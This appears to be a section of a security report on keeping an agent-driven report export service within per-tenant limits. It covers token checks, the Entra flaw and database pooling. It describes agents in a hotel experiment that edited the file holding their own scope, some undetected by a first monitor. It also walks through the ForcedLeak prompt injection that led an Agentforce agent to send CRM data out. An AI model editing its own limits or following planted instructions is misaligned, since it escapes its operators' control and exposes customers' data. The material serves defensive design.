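The audience check prevents what the draft calls substitution. If Alder's user gives a calendar application a token, the application's owner could present the same token to the export service. The signature, issuer and expiry are valid, so the export service can tell only from the audience that the login service meant the token for somebody else. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's MCP specification requires every server to check that a token was issued for it and forbids servers to pass a client's token on to another service. Clients have to name the intended server when they request a token, but some login services don't support this, so the operator should inspect a real token to see whether it contains an audience.

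Baig and colleagues tried seven kinds of bad login on the deployed hotel server, including an expired token, an unsigned token, a token with extra hotels added after signing, and a request that named the user only in a header. The server answered all seven with the "not authenticated" error. The test included no valid token, so a server that refused everyone would have produced the same result.

#### The tenant check and the Entra flaw

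A valid signature proves that the login service issued the token, but a login service with many tenants signs tokens for all of them. The service that receives the token must also check that the tenant in it owns the data in the request. In 2025 Microsoft learned that this check was missing in Entra ID, the login and directory service behind Microsoft 365 and Azure.

Microsoft's own services used Actor tokens to act on behalf of users. An old interface to the directory, Azure AD Graph, accepted these tokens without properly checking which tenant they came from. In *One Token to rule them all*, Mollema, who discovered the flaw, explains that a token from his own test tenant let him act as any user in another tenant, including its most powerful administrators. He tried this only on tenants he had access to, but he believes the flaw affected every tenant in the world, probably except those in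 separate national clouds.

The flaw was worse because the tokens lasted 24 hours, couldn't be revoked, and bypassed the access rules customers set for their own tenants. Reading a customer's directory also left no trace in that customer's logs. An alert from Abu Dhabi's financial centre, ADGM (2025), lists the same properties and gives the flaw the maximum severity score of 10, while the news site The Stack reports a score of 9.

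Mollema reported the flaw on July 14, 2025, and Microsoft corrected the validation code worldwide three days later. In August it also stopped applications from obtaining such tokens for the old interface. Microsoft told The Stack that it had found no evidence of abuse, but so little was logged that this is less reassuring than usual.

In the export service, the tenant can appear in the token, the web address (`alder.reports.example`), the report's database row and sometimes a field in the request. The application should use only the token's value to select the policy record, and should refuse the call if any of the other values differs from it.

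### Why the proxy removes identity headers

Many services put a reverse proxy, a program that receives all outside traffic, in front of the application. The proxy verifies the token and adds a header such as `X-Tenant: alder` to identify the caller. The application trusts the header because only the proxy is supposed to write it. But if the proxy leaves existing headers alone, a Cobalt user can send `X-Tenant: birch` and get Birch's permission to export anywhere.

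The hotel system's proxy removes every identity header that a client sends, whether or not any code reads it, so a developer can later add a tool that trusts `X-Tenant` without creating a vulnerability. The proxy has to recognise all spellings of each header's name, since some Python web servers treat `X-Tenant` and `X_Tenant` as the same header.

Like a gateway, the proxy protects only the traffic that goes through it. It is safer to forward the token itself and let the application verify it again, which takes well under a millisecond with a cached key.

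### Session state in Google's framework

Google's example of a database tool, described in the first section, stores the tool's policy in the session state. Session state is a set of named values that Google's Agent Development Kit keeps for each conversation. According to Google's *State*, several kinds of code can write to it:

| Writer | How | Can the model's words end up there? |
|---|---|---|
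| the application | initial values when it creates the session, or later events | only if the application copies them |
| callbacks | the context object | if the callback saves text from the conversation |
| tools | the context object | if the tool saves one of its arguments |
| the framework, with `output_key` set | it saves the agent's final answer under that name | always |

The model therefore can't write to the state directly, but ordinary tool code can do it on the model's behalf. This tool lets an agent remember a user's preferences:

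```python
def remember(key: str, value: str, tool_context: Context) -> str:
    """Save a user preference."""
    tool_context.state[key] = value
    return "saved"
```

If the same application keeps Alder's approved domain in the state as `allowed_domain`, the shopper can use the comment to ask the agent to remember `collector.example` under that name. If the agent does so, the next export to that domain passes the check. Both tools work as intended, and a reviewer who read only one of them would find nothing wrong. In the hotel experiment, some agents edited the file that held their own scope, which suggests that the risk doesn't depend on an attacker.

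Google provides a read-only view of the state only to functions that build the model's instructions, not to the tools and callbacks where a policy check would run.

A second problem is that stored limits can be out of date. State kept in a database survives restarts, so an Alder user who returns to a conversation after three weeks gets the limits from three weeks ago. A value's name also determines who shares it. The prefix `user:` shares a value across all of one user's conversations, and `app:` shares it with every user of the application, so a developer who stores `app:export_policy` while serving Alder also sets the policy for Birch and Cobalt. Values with the prefix `temp:` last for one request, so they don't go out of date, but the writing problem remains.

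Enforceable limits therefore don't belong in session state. Google's example mentions that the application can instead give the policy to the tool when creating it. That is sound if the application creates a new tool object for each run, but a tool created once at start-up would apply the first tenant's policy to everybody. Another option is a callback that looks up the record before each call, using the `user_id` that the application takes from the verified token and passes to the framework at the start of a run.

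State is still a good place to keep a copy of the limits for the model to read, since Google's framework can insert a value from the state into the agent's instructions. If something corrupts that copy, the check still refuses requests for a forbidden region.

### Mistakes in reading genuine claims

Baig and colleagues found two defects in their own code for reading tokens, and neither involved a forged token. In the hotel system, a user's permissions arrive as group names such as `/tenants/42/manager`, and the code extracts the number.

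The first defect concerned digits. In a Python regular expression, `\d` matches the digits of every script in Unicode, the international character standard, and `int()` converts them all. The Devanagari "४२" and the Arabic-Indic "٤٢" both become 42. An administrator looking at the login service would see separate groups, while the application treated them as one hotel. Somebody auditing the members of `/tenants/42/manager` would miss anyone who had access through the other spelling. The corrected code accepts only the characters 0 to 9 and refuses leading zeros, so each hotel has exactly one valid name:

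```python
GRANT = re.compile(r"/tenants/([1-9][0-9]*)/([a-z]+)")
match = GRANT.fullmatch(group)
```

In the second defect, the code skipped permissions it couldn't read and kept the rest. Nobody got data they shouldn't have, but the user lost access to a hotel without any error, and the support team would look for an ordinary bug. The code now refuses the whole token if a permission is malformed, except when a group such as `/tenants/42` doesn't name a role. It skips that group and writes a log entry, because an administrator can choose the group with a single wrong click, and refusing the token had locked a real user out of hotels they were entitled to.

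Skipping an unreadable entry is far worse when the entry is a restriction, as with Cedar's forbid rules. If the code drops an entry from `blocked_regions`, that region becomes available again.

To check the corrected parser, the researchers rebuilt the group names for every user in the production database and compared the resulting permissions with the database's own. The permissions all matched, and the parser refused no valid user. None of seven deliberate distortions of the names widened anyone's access.

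ToolHive's documentation describes similar problems. Login services send some claims as a list and others as text with spaces between the items. ToolHive can convert the text into a set, but Stacklok warns against using this for group names, because a group called `alder exports` would be split into `alder` and `exports`. Conversion also affects existing rules: one that looks for `mcp:tools` anywhere in the claim will then accept a longer permission that contains those characters. To find a user's groups, ToolHive tries several claim names in order and uses the first that exists. If the login service starts sending a `groups` claim, ToolHive therefore stops reading the `roles` claim that the rules were written for. An operator should test the rules again after any change at the login service, even if the rules themselves haven't changed.

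### How old a limit can be

Each copy of a limit can be out of date, and the delays add up. Suppose that the limits travel in the token, the login service caches policy records for five minutes, tokens last an hour and an agent's run can take 20 minutes. An Alder administrator removes a domain at 10:00. At 10:05 the login service issues a token from its old cached record, at 11:05 a user starts a run with that token, and at 11:25 the run makes its last export. In general,

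```
oldest possible limit = cache lifetime + token lifetime + length of run
```

which is 85 minutes here. If the application looks up the record for each call through a cache of its own, the oldest possible limit is the lifetime of that cache.

An old copy of the policy data causes different problems depending on whether a change adds or removes access. If Alder adds a region, the old copy causes refusals for a while. If Alder dismisses a marketing agency and removes its domain, the old copy still lets reports go to the agency.

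#### Why an old permission list is a security fault

Google's 2019 paper on Zanzibar, the system that checks permissions for products such as Drive and YouTube, explains why a short delay in applying a permission change can be a breach. In its example, Alice removes Bob from a document's list of readers, then asks Charlie to add new material to the document. If the permission check uses a copy of the list from before Bob's removal, Bob can read the new material even though Alice removed him before it was added. The paper calls this the "new enemy" problem.

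Reading the newest list for every check would fix this, but it is slow for a service spread over the world. Zanzibar held trillions of permission records and answered millions of checks per second. It requires only that the list be at least as new as the content being checked. When Charlie saves the new version, the application gets a marker of the current time from Zanzibar and stores it with the document. The application sends the marker with later checks, and Zanzibar may use any copy of the list that is no older than the marker. Bob might still open the old version for a few seconds after his removal, but that matters less because he could already have read it.

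The export service can do this with a version number. Each edit to Alder's record increases the number, and the application stores the current number with every report it saves. The check then compares the two:

```python
def policy_for(report):
    policy = cache.get(report.tenant)
    if policy is None or policy.version < report.policy_version:
        policy = read_from_primary(report.tenant)
        cache[report.tenant] = policy
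    return policy
```

If Alder removes the agency's domain at 10:00 and saves the salary report at 10:01, the report carries the new number. A server that still has the old record must reread it from the main database before exporting the report, since a replica may also be behind. The scheme does not protect reports saved before 10:00, so the settings screen should also clear the cached record whenever somebody removes a value.

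#### Revocation

A signed token is valid until it expires, and the login service can't revoke it. If an Alder employee leaves, a one-hour token may work for up to an hour after the administrator closes the account. The operator can issue tokens that last only a few minutes, but this increases traffic to the login service. The application can also check each call against a list of cancelled tokens. Since the export service already looks up the tenant's record on each call, it can check in the same query whether the user's account is still open.

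Whole tenants also leave, and in the hotel database, rows stayed in use after the company had marked their hotels' accounts as deleted. The tenant filter let these rows through because the tenant number still matched. The query builder now also checks that the tenant exists and is active, which added about 36 milliseconds to a query.

#### Approvals

The application should reread Alder's record when an approved call resumes. If a manager approves an export to the agency on Friday and the administrator removes the domain over the weekend, the export then fails on Monday. The application should also check that the manager still has the right to approve exports.

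If the limits have widened since Friday, the approved call can go ahead unchanged. An approval should apply only to the exact arguments the manager saw, and it should expire, perhaps after a few days, because the reason for the export may no longer apply.

### Data that stays behind for the next tenant

A limit can be correct, current and authentic but applied to the wrong tenant's request. Opening a database connection is slow, so most applications keep a pool of open connections and assign one to each request. The row-level security policy described earlier reads the tenant from a setting on the connection, `app.tenant`. If a request for Alder sets it and then returns the connection to the pool, the setting can remain. If the next request on that connection is for Birch and its code doesn't set the tenant, Birch's user receives Alder's reports.

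Baig and colleagues point out that no SQL statement is wrong in this case and that the audit trail shows nothing unusual. Their system opens a new connection for each request, which they consider the safeguard that a well-meaning colleague is most likely to remove for speed. Opening a connection took 638 milliseconds, compared with 30 for a typical query. Part of that was the private network link between the test machine and the database, so a server next to its database would lose much less time. After measuring this delay, they now think that a pool which resets the tenant each time it hands out a connection is worth reconsidering.

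In PostgreSQL, an application can tie the setting to a single transaction:

```sql
BEGIN;
SELECT set_config('app.tenant', 'alder', true);
SELECT * FROM reports;
COMMIT;
```

The third argument, `true`, makes PostgreSQL discard the value at the end of the transaction. A later request that doesn't set the tenant then gets an empty value or an error, and no rows. If a developer leaves out `BEGIN`, the value disappears before the query runs, so the query also returns no rows.

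Caches have the same weakness. A cache that stores results under `r-2209` alone bypasses the filtered connection and returns Alder's report to any user who asks for that ID, so every key needs to include the tenant. Web caches between the server and the user are harder to notice. When ToolHive filters a list of resource templates for one caller, it marks the response as private and not to be stored, so that a shared cache can't send that list to another caller.

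Tests that run one tenant at a time don't catch a tenant setting left on a pooled connection by an earlier request. A useful test limits the pool to a single connection, alternates requests for two tenants, Alder and Birch, and deliberately omits the tenant setting from some of them.

### Genuine data that is wrong

The measures so far protect a value from being changed or mixed up after somebody has entered it. Baig and colleagues state the limit of this work: "We enforce the syntax of claims, not their truth." If an administrator puts a receptionist into the wrong hotel's group, the signature is still valid, the parser accepts the name, and the database returns the wrong hotel's guests.

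The settings screen can help catch some of these errors. It can describe the effect of an edit in words ("Alder's users will be able to send reports to London, which is outside the EU") and list which of last month's exports the edit would have blocked or newly allowed. Someone who has read Alder's contract still has to check the record against it from time to time.

#### Attributes that users supply themselves

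Users supply some of their own attributes. Suppose the export service treats everyone with an `@alder.example` address as an Alder employee, but the sign-up form doesn't verify addresses. A stranger can then enter `anyone@alder.example` and receive a validly signed token with a false email claim. Login services that follow the OpenID Connect standard can send a second claim, `email_verified`, and a rule that relies on the address should require it to be true. Even then, verification proves only that the person could read mail at that address on the day of the test. A better design assigns users to tenants by invitation, or through a connection to the customer's own login system, and uses the address only to contact them.

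If users can edit the "country" field in their own profile and the gateway uses it to decide who may read individual records, a user in the EU can get around the rule by changing that field. Whoever writes the rules needs to know which claims the user can edit.

Software can directly test whether someone controls a domain. The operator can ask Alder to publish a short code in the DNS records of `alder.example`, which only someone who controls the domain can do. Salesforce requires comparable proof before customers may send email from a domain, either a published signing key or a verified entry on a list. An outside recipient such as a law firm may not want to publish anything for Alder, so a named person at Alder has to confirm the address for these entries.

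#### The expired domain on Salesforce's list

A domain that was safe when somebody approved it can later get a new owner. Researchers at Noma Security showed this in 2025 with Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for building agents that work with customer records. SecurityWeek's *Salesforce AI Hack Enabled CRM Data Theft* describes how companies can put a form for potential customers on their website, with the answers going into the customer database. An outsider could write instructions into the form. When an employee later asked the agent to process the entry, the agent could follow those instructions and send customer data to an outside server.

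A list of trusted domains should have prevented the last step, but one domain on Salesforce's list had expired and anyone could have registered it. The researchers named the attack ForcedLeak. SecurityWeek describes it as a demonstration and reports no theft of real data.

Salesforce took back the domain and began enforcing its list of trusted addresses on its agents' output. The company said in a statement quoted by The Hacker News (2025) that the services underneath Agentforce would apply the list, so a manipulated model can't avoid it. According to *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection*, an alert from Thailand's computer emergency team (ThaiCERT), Noma reported the problem on July 28, 2025, enforcement began on September 8, and the details became public on September 25. Salesforce's *Security Advisories* list, which runs to October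 2, 2025, has no entry for the problem.

Strict enforcement doesn't keep a list of trusted domains up to date. If an expired domain stays on the list, the agent's output could go to the domain's new owner with the platform's approval. Salesforce's customers now have their own lists to maintain. For Agentforce Coworker, which hides web addresses by default, Salesforce's *Add Trusted URLs for Agentforce Coworker (Beta)* tells administrators to enter a name and an address and save. The steps don't include recording who is responsible for the entry or when it should be reviewed. The example address is `https://docs.google.com`, which also hosts strangers' documents.

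The export service can check the registration date and owner of each approved domain every week and alert the operator when a registration is about to end or has changed. It should also watch subdomains, because a name like `help.alder.example` may still point to a supplier's server after Alder has cancelled the contract. On some hosting services, another customer can then claim that name and receive whatever Alder's users send there.

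### Controlling changes to the limits

The agent must not be able to edit its own limits. It is not enough to leave an `update_policy` tool out of its list, because a general database tool or a shell could do the same thing. The database should enforce the rule through separate accounts. In PostgreSQL, the policy history could look like this:

```sql
CREATE TABLE policy_change (
    tenant       text        NOT NULL,
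    version      integer     NOT NULL,
    policy       jsonb       NOT NULL,
    requested_by text        NOT NULL,
    approved_by  text        NOT NULL,
    reason       text        NOT NULL,
    changed_at   timestamptz NOT NULL DEFAULT now(),
    PRIMARY KEY (tenant, version),
    CHECK (requested_by <> approved_by)
);

GRANT SELECT ON policy_change TO agent_app;
GRANT SELECT, INSERT ON policy_change TO settings_app;
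```

The agent's application connects as `agent_app` and can only read. The settings screen connects as `settings_app` and can add a version but can't alter or delete an old one. If two administrators edit Alder's record at the same moment, both try to write version 15, and the database rejects the second instead of silently losing the first. To undo a mistake, the operator copies version 13 into a new version 16, and the history keeps every version.

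Customers may well want to ask an agent to "add our new agency to the approved domains". The agent can prepare the request, and an administrator can then confirm it on a screen outside the conversation that shows the exact domain. In August 2025, Salesforce similarly began requiring human confirmation before its standard agents reset a password, cancel an order or update a customer's contact details. It advised customers to do the same for sensitive actions they had built themselves.

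#### Who may change what

The right to export should be separate from the right to change export limits. Salesforce is introducing a specific permission for managing rules that can interrupt a user's activity, and a default rule that requires stronger authentication when someone exports more than 10,000 records from a report.

Removing a region or domain from an allowlist can only cause refusals, so it should take effect at once. Adding one, or changing the list to "unrestricted", can let data out, so it should wait for a second person's approval. The settings screen can identify a narrowing edit by checking that the new allowlist is a subset of the old one or, for a blocklist, that the old list is a subset of the new one. For these edits, the screen can enter a fixed name such as `auto-narrowing` as the approver, which satisfies the table's rule that two different names appear.

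If a supplier's domain takes three days to review and add, Alder's staff will ask for "unrestricted" to avoid the wait. The operator can let Alder's own administrators review changes to Alder's domains, because the platform's limits still apply to whatever they approve.

#### Expiry dates

Each approved domain should have an owner and an end date, after which `load_policy` leaves it out, so a forgotten entry fails closed. A reminder a month before the end date gives the owner time to renew it. Alder's own domain could reasonably expire after a year, and an agency's when its contract ends.

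The same rule would be too disruptive for Birch, because every export would stop on the day "unrestricted" expired. A review date that alerts the operator without changing the record works better there.

#### What the log needs to contain

Many systems log which user made a call and whether the check allowed it. To investigate an incident, the operator also needs to know the limits that the check used. A log entry for an export should contain the user, tenant, arguments, decision and version of the policy record.

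In the hotel experiment, the researchers found all 12 agents that had tampered with their own scope only by examining the scope in force at each call, which the log had recorded. Their first detector searched for calls that used an unexpected scope file and found five of the agents. It missed the other seven because they had edited the original file in place, so the file name looked normal. The log in the hotel system's production version lists the tables that a query touched but not the tenant filter. If a query for a manager of three hotels returns data from the wrong hotel, its log entry looks the same as one for a correct query.

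Logs can also attribute actions to the wrong party. Some agents in the experiment used another trial's scope file, and the log recorded their calls under that trial. One Claude trial therefore appeared to have obeyed an injection that it had resisted. The researchers separated the calls by time, because each trial's own calls fell within a few minutes. In the Entra case, changes made with Actor tokens appeared under the impersonated administrator's name, next to the display name of a Microsoft service. Mollema used that odd combination to write a search for abuse. An operator can make theft easier to spot by logging each request's origin, such as its network address and process, next to the identity in the token.

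Developers using Google's framework should change state only through the context object or events. If code fetches a session and edits its state directly, the change does not appear in the event history and probably will not be saved.

#### Tests on every release

The descriptions of the database that the code relies on can stop matching the database itself. The hotel system's query builder has a list that records, for each table, which column holds the tenant and whether the table keeps deleted rows and marks them as deleted. Three entries were wrong. One entry listed a table as not keeping deleted rows when it did, so the tools returned deleted records as if they were current. The team found the errors by writing a test that compares the list with the live database, and it now runs with the other tests.

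Each release of the export service should have to pass a cross-tenant test. The test system contains three tenants, Alder, Birch and Cobalt, and every record includes a marker unique to its tenant, such as `ALDER-7f3a`. The test calls every tool as an Alder user, including with Birch's report IDs, and fails if any result contains Birch's marker. It repeats this for each pair of tenants. It should get the list of tools from the running server, so that new tools are tested automatically.

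Some tests can't fail. An earlier version of the hotel system's checks recorded a fixed verdict regardless of what the query returned, and the researchers replaced it with a verdict based on the returned rows. A team can detect such a test by deliberately breaking the protection in a test copy, for example by removing the tenant filter, and checking whether the test fails.

The hotel system has no setting that turns off its masking of personal data, and its tests confirm this by trying several plausible setting names. The researchers reason that if there were such a setting, masking would turn out to be off on the day of an incident. The export service needs a switch because it has a log-only mode, but its release test can list every tenant still in that mode and fail if any has passed its end date.
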